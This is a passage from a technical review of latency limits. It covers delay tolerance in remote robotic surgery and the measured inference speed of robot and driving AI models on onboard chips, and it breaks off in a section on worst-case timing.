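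Seven weeks before Bartlett's team presented these results, Asif, Javaid and colleagues (2026) argued in *Latency thresholds in telesurgery* that claims for telesurgery went beyond the evidence. They consider delays under 200 ms ideal and 200 to 320 ms manageable with good equipment, and doubt that the evidence supports clinical use at longer delays. Their letter contains no new data. They object that researchers have not yet tested how well surgeons adapt, or how telesurgery works on ordinary and varied networks. This objection also applies to the cadaver study, which used an exceptionally stable connection. The cadaver study makes it credible that trained surgeons can dissect still tissue at 378 ms, but it provides very little evidence about how they would manage a patient who starts to bleed.

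### Lost commands and lost connections

Real networks also lose data, and tests with a constant delay don't show the effect of that loss. Zhang, Roodabeh and Alemzadeh (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service*, had 15 engineering students move pegs on a simulated board, passing each peg from one instrument to the other in mid-air. The researchers left the video alone but delayed the commands, dropped some of them, or cut the connection for up to three seconds at a time. The students made 1,080 transfers in total.

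| Condition | Time per peg | Pegs moved successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Normal connection | 22 s | 99–100% |
| Average delay of 100 ms | 27 s | 96% |
| Average delay of 300 ms | 34 s | 92% |
| Average delay of 500 ms | 48 s | 92% |
| 30% of commands lost in short bursts | 27 s | 98% |
| 30% lost in interruptions of up to 1 s | 47 s | 96% |
| 50% lost in interruptions of up to 2 s | 64 s | 98% |

Each transfer took longer by about 40 to 50 times the delay, as if the students had waited for the picture dozens of times per peg. Collisions rose from at most three per 90 transfers on a normal connection to 14 at 300 ms and 26 at 500 ms. Most happened during the mid-air handover, when the two instruments were closest together. But the students dropped more pegs at 300 ms than at 500 ms. Zhang and colleagues think people move more carefully when conditions are obviously bad.

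Losing 30% of the commands in short bursts barely mattered, because the console sends about a thousand a second. When the same share was lost to complete interruptions of the connection, the time the students took more than doubled. They could not tell when the connection had returned, so they kept making small test movements to find out.

Short, unpredictable interruptions were the hardest to handle. They led to 67 recoverable errors, such as collisions, drops and repeated attempts, compared with 37 for longer, steadier ones. None of the participants were surgeons, and pegs are rigid, so the percentages don't apply to an operation, although the contrast between scattered losses and complete interruptions probably does.

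### Why the proposed limits differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted, and whom and what it tested:

| | Tested on | Delay includes | Range tested | Limit proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | students, simulator | delay set in the simulator | 0–1,000 ms | 200 ms ideal, 300 ms suitable |
| Nankaku and colleagues | students and surgeons, moving targets | network and video processing | 0–300 ms | 100 ms |
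| Wang and colleagues | six surgeons, live pigs | network, video and robot | 170–320 ms | 320 ms |
| Bartlett and colleagues | surgeons, cadavers | network and robot | 78–378 ms | none found up to 378 ms |

Nankaku and colleagues' limit left out the mechanical delay of their robot, which was usually less than 100 ms. If they had included it, as Wang and colleagues did, their limit could be anything up to 200 ms. The choice of which delays to count can matter even more on a good network. *Social implementation of a remote surgery system in Japan* reports a network delay of 4 ms between two hospitals 150 km apart, but the image took 92 ms to get from the camera to the surgeon's screen.

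Differences in what each study counted as delay explain only part of the gap. Without the robot's 50 ms, the longest delay in the cadaver study is still 328 ms, more than three times the Japanese limit. The moving platform may account for some of the rest, because a surgeon who aims accurately at a delayed image still misses a moving target. But Nankaku and colleagues didn't run their tasks on a still platform, so it's impossible to tell from their data how much the movement contributed.

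The limit depends at least as much on what is measured. Nankaku and colleagues based theirs on completion time, which starts to rise with even small delays because surgeons slow down to avoid mistakes. Dropped objects and other faults rose steeply only at delays between 200 and 300 ms. For the same people and tasks, a limit based on faults would have been about twice as high. A surgeon removing a gallbladder can usually spare a few extra minutes, so the higher limit may be suitable for much of an operation, with the lower one used when time matters.

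Experience and practice further increase the delay surgeons can tolerate. Korte and colleagues found that operators improved strongly with practice and that experienced operators performed much better than novices. The tolerable delay also depends on the task. *Development of Teleoperated Robotic System for Remote Intraocular Microsurgery* describes an average delay of 429 ms as acceptable for operating inside the eye. Eye surgery is delicate, but it may tolerate delay better than faster work does if the surgeon moves slowly.

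A delay can also impair surgeons' work without bothering them. *A Review of Robotic Surgery* reports that the literature finds delays of up to 200 ms hardly noticeable, yet participants in the Japanese experiment were already slower at a delay of 70 ms. Surgeons asked whether a delay feels acceptable will therefore tend to accept delays that impair their work.

### Scaling down the surgeon's movements

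Surgeons can make a given delay less harmful by having the instrument move less than the hand. With a scaling factor s and a delay d, the instrument's position x at each step is

x(t + d) = x(t + d − 1) + s × (hand's movement at time t)

At a scaling factor of 0.2, a hand movement of 10 mm moves the instrument 2 mm. The overshoot shrinks in the same proportion, so the 15 mm in the example at the start of this section becomes 3 mm. But the surgeon has to move the hand farther, and sometimes press a clutch that disconnects the instrument while the hand returns to a comfortable position.

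Lim and colleagues first tested motion scaling on ten people without surgical experience, who used a computer mouse to click on targets with delays of up to 750 ms. With any delay, scaling factors of 0.4 and below reduced errors. The smallest factors also slowed people down, except at 750 ms. At that delay, people who moved at full scale probably lost as much time correcting their overshoots as they gained by moving faster.

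The researchers then repeated the test with a real surgical robot and a peg board, at delays of 200 and 500 ms. A force sensor under the board measured how hard the instruments pushed. With larger scaling factors, people worked faster but pushed harder. The longer delay slowed them down but had no significant effect on the force.

The best factor differed from person to person and generally fell as the delay grew. It also depended on how the researchers weighed speed against accuracy, a medical judgement that would change with the operation. Lim and colleagues propose fitting a simple statistical model to each surgeon, starting from other people's results so that the surgeon needs fewer practice runs.

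The robot's normal motion-scaling factor is 0.2, so its instruments move only a fifth as far as the surgeon's hands. A latency limit measured on one robot may therefore not hold on another with a different scaling factor, even if the surgeons and tasks are the same.

### What surgical societies and regulators recommend

*Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery* (Fong, Raptis and colleagues, 2026) calls for a total delay below 300 ms, and ideally below 200 ms, with little or no jitter and almost no lost data. These guidelines came from a consensus conference held in November 2025 by the Clinical Robotic Surgery Association, an international society. The expert panel approved this recommendation with 92% agreement. Bartlett, whose own team reported good results at 378 ms, is a co-author, as are employees of several companies that sell surgical robots or remote-surgery services.

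The same recommendation specifies a network that works 99.999% of the time. That allows about five minutes of failure a year, which could all come in the middle of one operation. The more important protection is probably a local surgeon who can do the operation or control a haemorrhage. This surgeon must be on site and, for operations with a high risk of bleeding, in the room during the critical parts.

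Japan's 2022 guidelines set a stricter end-to-end limit of 100 ms, according to *Toward safe clinical deployment of remote robotic surgery in Japan*. Mori, Hirano and colleagues (2026) have since updated them in *Clinical practice guidelines for telesurgery, 2nd Edition*. A study guide to the new edition, *Clinical Practice Guidelines for Telesurgery* (2026), says the 100 ms covers the network round trip and the time to compress and decompress the data. "End-to-end" is therefore misleading, because the limit excludes the robot's own delay. Nankaku and colleagues measured delay the same way and arrived at the same limit, and eight of that team's ten members also co-wrote the new guidelines.

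In *Expert Consensus‐Based Technical Guidelines for Remote Robotic‐Assisted Surgery and Procedures*, the robot industry set no single latency limit, leaving latency to be specified and tested for each use because the requirement varies. This is easier to defend than a single figure, given how much the experiments disagree, but it gives a hospital nothing to check a manufacturer's claim against.

None of these documents is law. The Japanese guidelines are presented as a reference for clinical use, although Japan does not currently permit an operation with no surgeon at the patient's side. *Implementation and preliminary clinical application of a robotic thoracic telesurgery program* describes a Brazilian team that set a maximum delay of 200 ms. The team attributed this limit to a 2022 resolution of Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine, which would make it the closest of these limits to an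 official one. The delay on the team's own connection never exceeded 12 ms.

China's medical-device regulator has approved a system for remote surgery. According to *Remote robotic surgery could redefine access to expert cancer care* (2026), a sponsored article in The Cancer Letter, surgeons in the United States carried out a first remote operation in 2025 with permission from the Food and Drug Administration, but the agency has not approved remote surgery for general use. Until a regulator clears a system, Fong and colleagues want an ethics committee to approve each programme. In practice, such a committee may decide how much delay is acceptable.

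### From surgeons to AI

An AI that controls the instruments from a computer in the operating room has inference time but no network delay. The delay in the experiments is added to the surgeons' own reaction time, so 300 ms of it is not equivalent to 300 ms of inference time. If surgeons react about as fast as the elite racing drivers mentioned earlier, who took 330 ms, a surgeon working with a 300 ms round trip would need 600 ms or more to react to something unexpected. An AI with a total latency of 300 ms would react in half that time, about as fast as a surgeon standing next to the patient.

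But people compensate for delay in ways that an AI may not. They notice it, slow down, wait for the picture to catch up and anticipate where the instrument will be, and they improve within a few attempts. A trained model compensates only if its designers build in that ability or train the model with the delay present. The robot arm described earlier that ran at ten commands a second became shaky when researchers increased the time its neural network took from 5 to 60 ms. The surgeons in the Japanese experiments worked about as well as usual with 29 ms of extra delay, and somewhat more slowly with 70 ms.

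Another difference is that a slow network still delivers the surgeon's movements to the robot in a continuous stream, though late. An AI that computes for a second and then sends one command leaves the robot without instructions in between. This is closer to the interruptions in Zhang and colleagues' experiment than to the delays. The students did especially badly when they couldn't predict the interruptions. If an AI's inference time doesn't vary much, its designers can at least measure it and plan the movements around it.

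An AI can also use the move-and-wait strategy, as the needle-implanting robot did. Like a surgeon, it can do so only while the tissue stays still and nothing is bleeding.

An AI-controlled robot could meet one of the limits set for surgeons and break another. The rabbit-appendectomy robot had a delay of 140 ms, including 85 ms from the arm, before counting its model's computing time. If the model needed another 100 ms, the total of 240 ms would meet the international recommendation. The Japanese limit doesn't count the arm's share, but the remaining 155 ms would still exceed it. Neither limit was meant for an AI, and the industry's technical guidelines explicitly exclude autonomous robots.

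## Measured speed of AI models on onboard chips

Most of the delays described so far come from sensors, networks and mechanical parts. When a large AI model is in control, inference (running the trained model to get an output) can take longer than all of these combined. Vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and instructions and output movements for a robot or a path for a car, are among the slowest. On one current robot computer, the fastest of 19 such models takes 77 milliseconds per output and the slowest takes 6.3 seconds.

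### Why operations per second do not predict latency

Chip makers advertise how many calculations a chip can do per second. But the chip also has to fetch the numbers it calculates with, above all the model's weights, the billions of values that make up a trained model. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can read them. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, present VLA-Perf, a program that estimates latency from both figures. For each operation in the model, it takes the larger of two times:

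time = max(calculations / calculations per second, bytes read / memory bandwidth)

It then adds up the results. Only the larger time counts because a chip can fetch data and calculate at once.

*End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) applies the same kind of formula to a model that steers a lunar rover. The formula gives a minimum of 108 ms on NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a desktop graphics card, and 340 ms on the Jetson AGX Thor, NVIDIA's current computer for robots. Thor has the slightly higher advertised speed, at 250 trillion calculations a second in a common 16-bit format, compared with 210 trillion for the desktop card. But Thor reads 273 gigabytes (GB) a second from its memory, while the desktop card reads 1,792.

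Real systems are slower than these minimums. The rover model took 225 ms on the desktop card, about twice the calculated time. Careful programming narrows the gap. Jiang and colleagues compared their predictions with a version of π0, a widely used robot model, that had been optimized for speed on an older desktop card, the RTX 4090. That version took 20 to 37 ms, depending on the number of cameras, compared with a predicted 15 to 30 ms.

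### The cost of each token

Memory bandwidth matters most for models that write their output one token at a time, as chatbots do. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to run the whole model again for every token. The weights of a large model don't fit into the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units, so the chip has to read all of them from main memory each time. This sets a minimum:

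time per token ≥ size of the weights / memory bandwidth

A model with 7 billion weights of one byte each takes up 7 GB. Thor reads memory at 273 GB a second, so it needs 25.6 ms to read the weights for each token. An answer of 50 tokens therefore takes at least 1.28 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 18 metres.

The arithmetic takes almost no time by comparison. Each weight needs about two calculations per token, a multiplication and an addition, or about 14 billion per token in total. Thor can do 517 trillion a second with one-byte numbers, so it finishes in 0.03 ms and spends the other 99.9% of the time waiting for data. Engineers call such a program memory-bound. A chip with ten times the arithmetic speed and the same memory would not write the 50 tokens any sooner. Storing each weight in half a byte would cut the minimum time to 0.64 seconds.

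Measured times come close to the minimum. *VFlash* (Chou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 35 to 39 ms per token for a model with 4 billion weights on Thor. At the common size of two bytes per weight, the minimum is 29 ms. The same model took 4.7 to 6.0 ms per token on an H100, a data-centre chip with much faster memory. *Efficient VLA Inference via Retrieval-Based Speculation and Hardware Acceleration* (2026) also found models of this kind far too slow for real-time use on Thor. Generating tokens took 69.5% of the time in a standard set of robot tasks and left most of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

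### Whole movements in a few passes

Some models generate a robot's movements together instead of one token at a time. Parallel decoding produces the whole sequence in a single pass. Flow matching starts from a random sequence of movements and corrects all of it at each step, typically for five to ten steps, often with a smaller network than the one that interprets the images. In both methods, a longer sequence doesn't need more passes.

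*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which describes a driving model from NVIDIA, compares two ways of generating the car's path on the same graphics card. Generating the path as 127 tokens took 222 ms. Flow matching took 8.75 ms, using five steps, and its path was slightly closer to the one a human driver took.

Chou and colleagues added a small network that fills in all the coordinates of a path at once. On Thor, this took 72 ms for a path of 36 tokens and 78 ms for one of 84, which would have taken about three seconds token by token. The one-pass paths were also more accurate in their robot tests. The method did worse at drawing boxes around objects in crowded images, where the accuracy score fell from 60 to 39. The score recovered when the main model redid the doubtful boxes token by token, but this was slower.

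### Why a server can batch and a car cannot

Data centres use each reading of the weights to serve many users, which is called batching. If 20 people are each waiting for a token, the chip reads the weights once and uses them for all 20. In the example above, each person's token would still take 25.6 ms, but the chip would produce 20 tokens in that time. Going by Thor's specifications, reading the weights would remain slower than the arithmetic until the batch reached about 950 requests, ignoring the data specific to each request.

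A chip's total output in a data centre is therefore a poor predictor of how fast it will process data from a single car. The car has only one current situation to deal with. It could collect 20 images from a camera that takes 30 a second and process them together, but the first would be over 0.6 seconds old before processing began.

A robot can, however, compute several possible responses to the same moment in one batch. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) measured π0.5, the successor to π0, on Thor. One sequence of movements took 127 ms, and a batch of 20 took 267 ms, about twice as long. Batching is useful if another program can pick the best sequence, but it doesn't shorten the 127 ms needed to produce one.

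*ActionFlow* (Dai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) processes successive images in a batch. While the chip starts on the newest image, it also generates the second token for the previous image, the third token for the one before that, and so on. This produced 2.55 times as many answers per second on OpenVLA, a robot model with 7 billion weights.

But each answer takes longer with this pipeline, because OpenVLA generates seven tokens for each movement and each token needs its own round. Dai and colleagues put the model's speed without pipelining at three answers a second on the Jetson AGX Orin, the generation before Thor, so an answer arrives a third of a second after its image. If pipelining raises the rate to 7.7 answers a second, each round takes 131 ms, and an answer arrives after about 0.9 seconds.

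### Nineteen configurations on one chip

*VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest set of measurements. It covers 18 open robot models running on Thor, in 19 configurations because one model was tested with two ways of producing movements. Each configuration got the same two camera images and the same instruction, with all optional speed-ups switched off. Timing started when the images arrived and stopped when the model had computed the movements, so it included preparing the images but not the time taken by the camera or the motors.

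The slowest configuration took 82 times as long as the fastest, and differences in the number of weights accounted for only 9% of the variation (on a logarithmic scale). GR00T N1.7 has 3.1 billion weights and took 119 ms. VLA-0 has 3.8 billion and took 6.3 seconds, because it outputs movements as decimal numbers, which require 208 tokens. OpenVLA-OFT has twice as many weights as VLA-0, but it uses parallel decoding and took 250 ms.

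The model MolmoAct2 can produce movements through flow matching or as tokens with the same weights, which allows a direct comparison. Flow matching took 553 ms and tokens took 1,275 ms. DeepThinkVLA generates reasoning text before it produces a movement. It took 2.4 seconds with the reasoning and 142 ms when Xu and colleagues suppressed it, though they point out that its task performance without the reasoning would need to be tested.

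Xu and colleagues also report that 10 of the 19 configurations keep up with a robot arm that makes 20 movements a second. This measures throughput, because they divide each model's latency by the number of movements it produces. π0.5 takes 405 ms to produce 50 movements, or about 8 ms per movement. But the arm needs two and a half seconds to carry out those movements, and by the last one the image used to plan them is almost three seconds old. The arm moves smoothly, but it can't react to anything that happens after the image is taken unless it discards part of the plan.

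The same models also ran on an AMD computer with 256 GB a second of memory bandwidth, almost the same as Thor's, and less than a quarter of Thor's arithmetic speed. Four of the 19 configurations were faster on the AMD computer. VLA-0, whose speed should depend almost entirely on memory bandwidth, took 17.9 seconds, nearly three times as long as on Thor. The 6% difference in bandwidth can't explain that gap, and much of it probably comes from software that makes poor use of the AMD chip. The bandwidth calculation gives the shortest possible time, and a model can easily take several times as long.

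### Five times the arithmetic, 1.4 times the speed

A comparison of two generations of the same product line shows how little arithmetic speed helps. In *Characterizing VLA Models*, Vishwanathan, Subramanian and Raghunathan (2026) ran MolmoAct-7B, an earlier relative of MolmoAct2, on Orin and Thor. By their figures, Thor has five times Orin's arithmetic speed but ran the model only 1.4 times as fast. That is close to the ratio of their memory bandwidths, which is 1.34 (273 GB a second for Thor and 203 for Orin). Xu and colleagues list about half that arithmetic speed for Thor, but even that would be 2.6 times Orin's.

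The model spent about 75% of the time generating its reasoning and its movements. Vishwanathan and colleagues wanted ten answers a second, or 0.1 seconds per answer. They put the model's latency at 200 to 300 times that, or 20 to 30 seconds.

They also simulated chips that don't exist yet. Giving Thor GDDR7, the kind of memory in recent graphics cards, would raise its bandwidth to about 1,000 GB a second. The 50-token answer in the earlier example would then take at least 0.35 seconds instead of 1.28. In the simulations, faster memory helped a great deal, but models with tens of billions of weights still fell well short of ten answers a second. The simulator's predictions are 70 to 90% accurate for existing chips, and the shortfall is large enough that such an error would hardly matter.

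### What better software and smaller models gain

Xu and colleagues tuned two of their models step by step. For this test, π0.5 produced ten movements instead of 50. Its latency on Thor fell from 318 to 44 ms. Compiling the program, so that the chip runs it as one unit instead of thousands of small jobs, made it 2.5 times as fast. A runtime written specially for such models increased the speed by another factor of 1.8, and storing each weight in one byte or half a byte increased it by a further factor of 1.6. The latency of GR00T N1.7 fell from 119 to 46 ms.

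These speedups can change what the robot does. Compiling π0.5 sometimes reversed a command to open or close the gripper. One-byte weights barely changed the movements, and half-byte weights changed those of π0.5 somewhat more. The fastest software worked with only two of the 18 models, and only on NVIDIA's chip.

As the AI chip's share of the work shrinks, other parts of the computer matter more. Preparing the images for GR00T N1.7 took 12% of the time before tuning and 39% afterwards. That work runs on the CPU, and a third of it was waking idle cores. After tuning, memory bandwidth still limited the flow-matching steps on Thor, but most other stages ran well below what the hardware allows.

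Xie, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *TurboVLA* that a robot doesn't need a large language model if the instruction already says what to do. Their redesigned model uses one small network for the images and another for the instruction, lets the two exchange information, and outputs a whole sequence of movements at once. It has 0.2 billion weights and takes 31 ms on an RTX 4090, compared with 239 ms for π0.5 on the same card. In LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, TurboVLA succeeded in 97.6% of trials and π0.5 in 96.9%.

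Part of that advantage comes from software. Xie and colleagues timed the older π0 at 219 ms, but the tuned version that Jiang and colleagues used took 20 to 37 ms on the same kind of card. The setups differed, but probably not enough to explain a factor of six or more. A tuned π0 might therefore be about as fast as TurboVLA, although TurboVLA could presumably gain from tuning too. TurboVLA's small size is a more certain benefit, because Thor could read the whole model in 3 ms even with four bytes per weight.

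LIBERO's instructions describe the task fully, and Xie and colleagues trained their model on the same kinds of task. A surgeon likewise told the rabbit-appendectomy robot which phase of the operation it was in. A car that meets a policeman waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road gets no such instruction, and situations like that are the main argument for models that reason.

### A driving model that reasons in text

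NVIDIA's Alpamayo family is the best-documented example of such a model. For each set of camera images, the model writes a short explanation of what it will do and why, then uses flow matching to produce a path for the next 6.4 seconds. According to NVIDIA, people had downloaded the models more than 600,000 times by August 2026.

Alpamayo-R1's best-known latency is 99 ms, just under the 100 ms target from 2018. This includes 3 ms for encoding the images, 17 ms for processing the input, 70 ms for generating 40 tokens of reasoning and 9 ms for generating the path. NVIDIA's engineers measured these times on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a workstation graphics card. They also had the model drive a test car on city streets without human intervention.

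The model NVIDIA has released, Alpamayo 1.5, has 10 billion weights and is much slower. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) timed it at 717 ms on the same type of card and 3.77 seconds on Thor. By the time Thor delivers a path, more than half of the period the path covers has passed, and a car at 50 km/h has travelled 52 metres.

The 99 ms figure is almost certainly for a smaller version. It works out to 1.75 ms per token, and on that type of card the 10-billion-weight model took 11 ms per token even after Li and colleagues improved the software. Many of the experiments in *Alpamayo-R1* use a version with 0.5 billion weights, which could plausibly reach that speed.

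Li and colleagues then reduced the latency to 151 ms on the workstation card and 944 ms on Thor. The model has already processed three of every four images it receives, so they reused the earlier results. A small network predicts several words of the reasoning at once, and the large model checks them together, so it reads its weights less often. They also skipped half the flow-matching steps and stored most weights in four bits each.

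In 100 simulated drives, the faster version had a lower collision rate than the slower one (0.15 versus 0.19) but a higher rate of driving in the wrong lane (0.51 versus 0.45). Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The results suggest that the shortcuts did not make the driving much worse, but either version would be dangerous on the road.

Producing several alternative paths takes longer still. By default, Alpamayo writes separate reasoning for each path. Six paths took 14.6 seconds on Thor, or 1.5 seconds with the improvements. In *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) had all the paths share one piece of reasoning and removed unnecessary copying of data. This cut latency by up to 69% on a small desktop computer, and the paths remained about as varied. Before these changes, preparing the input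 alone took 250 ms on that machine, two and a half times the 100 ms target.

NVIDIA intends carmakers to use these models to train smaller ones, which then run on the DRIVE AGX Thor, the version of the chip for vehicles. It describes the larger models as "cloud-side teacher models, not in-vehicle runtimes". In an announcement of Alpamayo 2 Super, the newest and largest of the family, NVIDIA likewise recommends large reasoning models in the cloud and smaller, specialised ones in the car.

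To write 40 tokens in 100 ms, a chip with Thor's memory bandwidth of 273 GB a second could read at most 0.68 GB per token. That limits the model to about 0.7 billion one-byte weights, and a model that size would leave no time to process the camera images or compute the path. Guessing several tokens at once would raise that limit, perhaps three to five times, but it would still be far below the 34 billion weights of Alpamayo 2 Super.

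Other driving models that use language vary just as widely in latency. *AutoMoT* (2026) lists 430 ms for SimLingo, 1.1 seconds for AutoVLA in its fast mode, 10.5 seconds for AutoVLA in its slow mode, and 117 ms for its own model. These latencies weren't measured on car computers, and the chips differ or aren't named, so the list is a better guide to the range of speeds than to how the models rank.

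### What is in the cars

NVIDIA's *High-Performance In-Vehicle Computing for Autonomous Vehicles* describes the company's current platform for driverless cars, which has 14 cameras, nine radars, a laser scanner, 12 ultrasonic sensors and two DRIVE AGX Thor chips on one board. The second chip doesn't halve the latency of a model that runs on only one. Engineers could split the model between the chips, but then neither could take over if the other failed, which is one reason for having two.

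Standard benchmarks for car computers have focused on perception. The first round of MLPerf Automotive, an industry benchmark, came out in August 2025 and timed networks that detect objects or label the parts of an image. These networks need only one pass per image, so a chip can run them quickly and still be slow at generating text.

Carmakers can update a model over the air, but they can't increase a car's memory bandwidth without replacing its computer. Tesla introduced its Hardware 3 computer in 2019 and sold cars with it as having the hardware they needed for full self-driving. In January 2025, its chief executive, Elon Musk, acknowledged that the company would have to replace that computer for customers who had bought the self-driving software.

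### Power and heat

Putting a desktop graphics card in the car would be the simplest way to make these models faster, but its power draw is an obstacle. The RTX 5090 in the lunar rover comparison draws up to 575 watts and Thor up to 130, so the desktop card needs over four times the power for about three times the speed. An electric car that uses 15 kilowatt-hours per 100 km draws an average of 7.5 kilowatts at 50 km/h. The desktop card would add almost 8% to that and Thor less than 2%, not counting cooling.

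All of that power turns into heat, and a chip that gets too hot slows itself down, which engineers call thermal throttling. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the obstacles to running large models on robots, lists heat and battery drain among the eight main ones. Short tests can miss throttling. Xu and colleagues' timed runs on Thor lasted about two minutes at most, but a car may have to drive for hours in summer.

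Grover and colleagues also point out that on most onboard chips the sensors and the AI model share one memory. When a burst of camera data arrives, less bandwidth is left for reading the model's weights, so each token takes longer to generate. Most laboratory measurements don't capture this slowdown because they use stored images.

In their survey, Grover and colleagues consider arithmetic and heat the main limits on models that refine movements step by step. But Xu and colleagues measured such models on Thor and found the refinement steps memory-bound, because each step handles only 10 to 41 tokens. The measurements are more convincing for the models they cover, though arithmetic and heat could still limit models that process many more tokens per step.

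A surgical robot in a hospital has mains power and can stand next to a workstation, so results for desktop cards are more relevant to it. On such a card, tuned or small models produce an output in 20 to 40 ms, less than the 85 ms that the arm in the rabbit operations took to start moving.

### How the measured times compare with the limits

The table below compares measured latencies with three time limits for driving: the 100 ms target from 2018, the 350 ms budget of the Honda design, and the 1.15 seconds that the United Nations' model driver takes to start braking. The last column gives the strictest limit each latency meets. All three limits also cover steps other than inference, so a model that only just meets one here would miss it in a car. Most of the models control robot arms and are included only as a guide to speed. The 300 ms limit that surgeons recommend for telesurgery would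 divide the models the same way as the 350 ms budget.

| Model | How it produces its output | Chip | Latency | Strictest limit met | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurboVLA | all movements in one pass | RTX 4090 (desktop) | 31 ms | 100 ms | Xie and colleagues |
| π0.5, tuned, ten movements | flow matching | Thor | 44 ms | 100 ms | Xu and colleagues |
| X-VLA | flow matching | Thor | 77 ms | 100 ms | Xu and colleagues |
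| OpenVLA-OFT | parallel decoding | Thor | 250 ms | 350 ms | Xu and colleagues |
| π0.5, untuned, 50 movements | flow matching | Thor | 405 ms | 1.15 s | Xu and colleagues |
| DeepThinkVLA | written reasoning, then movements | Thor | 2.4 s | none | Xu and colleagues |
| VLA-0 | token by token | Thor | 6.3 s | none | Xu and colleagues |
| Alpamayo-R1, probably a small version | written reasoning, then flow matching | RTX 6000 Pro (workstation) | 99 ms | 100 ms | *Alpamayo-R1* |
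| Alpamayo 1.5, accelerated | written reasoning, then flow matching | RTX 6000 Pro (workstation) | 151 ms | 350 ms | Li and colleagues |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | written reasoning, then flow matching | RTX 6000 Pro (workstation) | 717 ms | 1.15 s | Li and colleagues |
| Alpamayo 1.5, accelerated | written reasoning, then flow matching | Thor | 944 ms | 1.15 s | Li and colleagues |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | written reasoning, then flow matching | Thor | 3.8 s | none | Li and colleagues |

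## Worst-case timing and hardware faults

Most latencies measured for AI models on onboard chips are averages or medians, which give little information about the slowest responses. Suppose a car's computer makes ten decisions a second, taking 50 ms for 9,999 of every 10,000 and two seconds for the other one. The average is only 50.2 ms, but about every 17 minutes the car drives for two seconds on an outdated decision, covering 28 metres at 50 km/h. This computer would meet even Lin and colleagues' strict target, which applies to 99.99% of responses.

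Even rarer delays matter once there are many cars. A delay that happens once in a billion decisions occurs about every 28,000 hours of driving, or about every three days in a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day. Road tests can't rule out such a delay. If late responses are independent of each other, engineers need about 30,000 on-time responses in a row, or 50 minutes of driving, to be 95% sure that fewer than one in 10,000 is late. To be equally sure that fewer than one in a billion is late, they would need more than nine years of nonstop driving.

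### Why response times vary

Some object detectors have more work to do when a scene contains more objects. *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and Shi, 2022) timed detectors on recorded street scenes. Two of them first propose regions that might contain an object and then examine each one. The time for their last processing step rose almost exactly in line with the number of objects they found (a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match). For YOLOv3, which examines a fixed number of regions, the correlation was only 0.43.

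Simulated rain made two of the networks faster. In the heaviest rain, a lane detector's average time fell from 229 to 190 ms because it found fewer possible lane markings. A fast answer can therefore be a sign that the network is missing things.

The number of objects is not always enough to predict a delay. *FALCON* (Que, Liu and Yao, 2026) tested a network that saves time by skipping empty space. The network's slowest response took 2.75 times as long as the median, but its latency was almost uncorrelated with the number of objects.

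Programs also slow each other down when they share a chip's memory. *Ripple* (2026) measured the effect on a chip with the same nominal bandwidth as Thor. The CPU could read 150 GB a second while the GPU worked from its own cache (a small, fast memory), but only 85 GB a second when both used main memory. In a related test, the time for a single read rose from 126 to 284 nanoseconds. A program that normally spends half of a 40 ms run waiting for such reads would take about 65 ms with the same code and input.

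A graphics processor runs a neural network as a series of short programs called kernels, and an urgent kernel may have to wait for a less important one to finish. In *UrgenGo*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran two object detectors on one graphics card. The second detector lengthened the first one's 95th-percentile latency by 30%, even though the first had higher priority. They then replayed recordings from a self-driving bus through ten chains of tasks with deadlines of 60 or 120 ms. The card's standard scheduler missed about 20% of the deadlines. Their own scheduler, which holds back less urgent kernels, missed 6.4%.

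Whether a system meets its deadlines depends heavily on how engineers set up the computer. *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (2026) tested small networks that have to answer 1,000 times a second. When four other programs competed for the same processor core, one network on a data-centre graphics processor missed 18,937 of 20,000 deadlines. Giving it real-time priority in the operating system solved the problem. On Que and colleagues' board, however, real-time priority made the slowest responses even slower, but reserving whole processor cores worked.

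Thermal throttling causes longer slowdowns. A chip whose clock runs 30% slower needs 114 ms for calculations that normally take 80 ms, and it may stay slow for minutes. Que and colleagues set each chip's deadline 10% above its median computing time. An overheated Jetson Orin missed 0.5% of its deadlines, or one every 20 seconds at ten decisions a second.

### A field study of driverless test cars

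*Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), an early study, recorded such delays on the road. Its data came from the test fleet of Pony.ai, a driverless-car company where some of the researchers worked. In three months, the cars drove 2,000 miles (3,200 km) over more than 200 hours. Perception took 74% of the computer's response time. Most of that time was spent processing laser-scanner data, according to their companion paper, *Driving Scenario Perception-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles*. Close, densely packed obstacles took longest because they reflect more laser light and so produce more data.

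The scanner delivered a new scan every 100 ms. When processing took longer than that, each scan delayed the next, and the response time of the whole system rose much faster. These overruns either occurred a few times in isolation or continued for more than 100 scans in a row, which is over ten seconds. This pattern weakens Dehler and colleagues' argument that the next response will very probably be on time.

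In one incident, an SUV sped through a junction that the test car was about to enter. The computer recognised the SUV within one scan interval, and the car braked hard. Zhao and colleagues write that slightly slower perception would have led to a collision.

The same delay would have been harmless on an empty road. Zhao and colleagues therefore argue that average, tail and maximum latency all fail to capture safety. They propose a safety score, which they derive most clearly in a later version of the work, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Safety Score*. It converts each response time t into a distance, using the RSS rule for safe gaps:

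score = w × [α(θ² − t²) + β(θ − t)]

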